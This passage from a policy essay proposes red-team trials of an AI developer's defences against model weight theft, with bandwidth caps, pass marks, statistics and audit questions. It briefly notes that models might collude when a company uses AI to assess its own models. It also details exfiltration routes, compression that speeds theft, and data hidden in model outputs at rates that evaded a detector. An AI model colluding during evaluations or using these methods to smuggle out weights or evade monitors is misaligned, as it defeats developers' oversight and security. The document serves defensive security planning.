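The NRC's staff argued that ratings made plants defensive, and harsh penalties for losing a mock attack could do the same to an AI developer. It would be better to penalise a developer for failing to make repairs or for breaking the rules of the test. Before the test, the board could agree that if the testers take the decoy, the company will not put a more capable model on those systems until they pass a retest. This could delay a release by weeks, so the company would be tempted to drop the rule when a competitor was ahead. In California, it could make the rule binding by including it in its published safety framework.

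Governments could also use their purchasing to penalize poor results. Rosen and Covino suggest that buyers might accept only audits by accredited firms. A government customer could go further and require that a developer has been tested recently and has fixed every serious problem found.

Brundage and colleagues propose a shortened public report and a full one for the board and, in some cases, regulators. After a mock attack, the short report could name the testers and give the dates, the access they started with, and whether they reached the target. Before the test begins, the company should promise to publish this report, because otherwise it will be tempted to publish only when the testers fail.

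### When the developer's own model attacks

AI models can act as what Meserole calls "friendly attackers", making hundreds of trials affordable. But when a developer tests itself with its own model, the same company supplies both the attacker and the defender, as Wackenhut did at many power plants. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that models might collude when a company uses AI to assess the risks of its internal models.

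Engineers can look for the model's blind spots by planting flaws. If they hide 20 and the model finds 16, its success rate on flaws of that kind is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 percent. The engineers must remove the flaws afterwards, and they can plant only the kinds they think of.

Comparing the model's findings with an outside team's gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. If the model finds 40 flaws and the outside team finds 30, with 20 in common, the model has found two thirds of the outsiders' flaws. If it has also found two thirds of all flaws, there are about 60 in total. Together the two found 50, so both missed about 10. This estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same kinds of flaw, as they may when the outsiders also use the developer's model. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want several teams with "no shared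 dependencies" at their highest level of audit.

A developer could also run another company's downloadable model on its own computers, which would keep rivals from learning about the developer's weaknesses. That model may be worse at hacking, but it will probably have different blind spots from the developer's own. Rosen and Covino propose a government pilot in which AI systems carry out penetration tests of federal networks. Having human red teams attack the same networks could show what the models missed.

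### A worked test plan

A hypothetical developer has a model of 500 billion numbers, each taking two bytes, so the file is 1 terabyte. The developer caps all traffic leaving the servers that hold the model at 10 megabits per second. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed such caps in 2024. The file contains 8 trillion bits, so a thief using the full limit would need 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days, to copy it. If the developer detects the theft after 24 hours, the thief will have copied 108 gigabytes, about 11 percent of the file.

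A thief can shrink the file before sending it, so a pass mark of 24 hours leaves less margin than it seems to. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, replaced groups of weights with the closest match from a shared list, then repaired the damage with further training. They made a small model 16 times smaller with a loss of only 1.6 percent on a knowledge test. The repair used about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training. A company that serves customers wants compressed weights it can run straight away, but a thief can repair them later.

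| Copy | Size | Time to send it at the cap | Share gone after 24 hours | Share gone after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 GB | 9.3 days | 11% | 0.5% |
| 16 times smaller | 62.5 GB | 14 hours | All | 7% |
| 100 times smaller | 10 GB | 2.2 hours | All | 45% |

The last row is more speculative. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress even better, but mainly by measuring how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, without testing the repaired model.

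Compression also helps a thief escape detection. If the defenders have a 20 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief gets the original file out undetected about 13 percent of the time and the copy that is 16 times smaller about 88 percent of the time.

The developer therefore sets a pass mark of 4.5 gigabytes, the most that can leave in one hour under the cap. The mark is set in data instead of time because a careful thief may send more slowly, and at 1 percent of the cap, 4.5 gigabytes takes 100 hours. The developer assumes, as Brown and colleagues do, that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. If a thief could make good use of 45 percent of a compressed copy, the pass mark would have to be lower.

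The limit must apply to the servers' combined traffic. If a hundred servers each had their own 10-megabit allowance, a thief using all of them would need about eight minutes to send the copy that is 16 times smaller. The limit must also leave room for the data customers need, as *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out. In 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* called the company's limits "preliminary". Anthropic hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected. A trial of this kind would show how close a developer had come to that goal.

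For 12 weeks, testers make 29 attempts at random times, including nights and weekends. They start with access to a server that holds a decoy, and try to send out 4.5 gigabytes of it at speeds between 1 and 100 percent of the cap. They choose at random among five routes:

- an ordinary upload
- traffic disguised as a backup
- an engineer's laptop
- a supplier's maintenance account
- data hidden in the model's answers to customers

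The testers also make some large transfers that the company has approved. A defence that blocked everything would catch all 29 thefts, but engineers would soon demand exemptions from it.

If the defenders stop all 29 attempts, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that they would miss fewer than 10 percent of attempts chosen in the same way. The evidence for each of the five routes is weaker, because each gets only about six attempts. Stopping all six rules out, at the same confidence, only a miss rate above 39 percent on that route, and a thief who finds the weakest route won't choose at random. Showing that the miss rate is below 10 percent on every route would take 29 attempts on each, or 145 in all. If each attempt takes two testers one day, at an assumed $2,000 per person per day, the price rises from $116,000 to $580,000.

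Repeating one method is cheaper but teaches much less. If the alarms always catch 80 percent of possible methods and never catch the other 20 percent, testers who pick one method at random and use it 29 times have an 80 percent chance of being caught every time, which would give the company a clean record. With 29 unrelated methods, the chance is about 0.15 percent. Real attackers adapt their techniques to the defences they meet, as NIST noted about attacks on AI systems, so they would look for the methods that the alarms miss.

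The company must also decide in advance what happens if the defenders miss one attempt. It could repair the fault and start again from zero, or plan 46 attempts from the outset and accept one miss, which also supports the conclusion that the miss rate is below 10 percent. It shouldn't plan 29 attempts and extend the series to 46 only after a miss, because a defence with a 10 percent miss rate would then have about a 7 percent chance of passing, above the company's intended limit of 5 percent.

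Passing these trials doesn't show that small secrets are safe. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes an alarm that checks each of a model's responses for hidden data and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level. Some attackers who hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token, or piece of a word, escaped detection for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing even the copy that is 16 times smaller would take about 17 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500. The company therefore needs separate trials for passwords, keys and research secrets. It could also require every outgoing message to match an incoming request, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends.

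The plan also includes one six-month campaign by a different team, which starts outside the company and receives help if it gets stuck. This team looks for routes nobody listed and can try a leak too slow for the short trials. A single campaign provides very little evidence about the failure rate, but any new route it finds should be added to the list for later trials. After the first 12 weeks, two or three surprise attempts a month would help the company notice when a change to its systems had weakened the defence.

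If everything goes well, the developer can report that its staff stopped 29 attempts by five routes before 4.5 gigabytes had left, and that a separate team failed to remove the decoy in six months. This would be good evidence that the developer could stop a competent criminal group using similar methods. It would be much weaker evidence that the developer could stop an intelligence service, that a supplier that refused to take part was secure, or that the developer's own systems would be secure a year later.

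### Questions for judging a reported pass

A company can decline some of these questions for good reasons, especially those about unrepaired faults.

1. Who chose and paid the testers, and could the company have dismissed them for a bad result?
2. What were they trying to reach, and did they have to get it out of the network or only open it?
3. Which attackers were they imitating, and what could those attackers do that the testers couldn't?
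4. What access did they start with, and what help did they get later?
5. Which systems, buildings and suppliers were off limits, and who refused permission?
6. Which defenders, including AI systems, could have known about the test in advance?
7. Did the company change its staffing, alarms or traffic limits shortly before the test?
8. How many attempts did the testers make, by how many different methods, and who set the pass mark?
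9. How much data had left when the defenders stopped each attempt, and did their logs agree with the testers' notes?
10. If AI models did the testing, who made them, and did the same models help build or guard the system?
11. What faults did the testers find, and has anyone attacked the repaired systems again?
12. What has the company changed since the test?
13. How many other tests did the company run in the same period, and what were the results?
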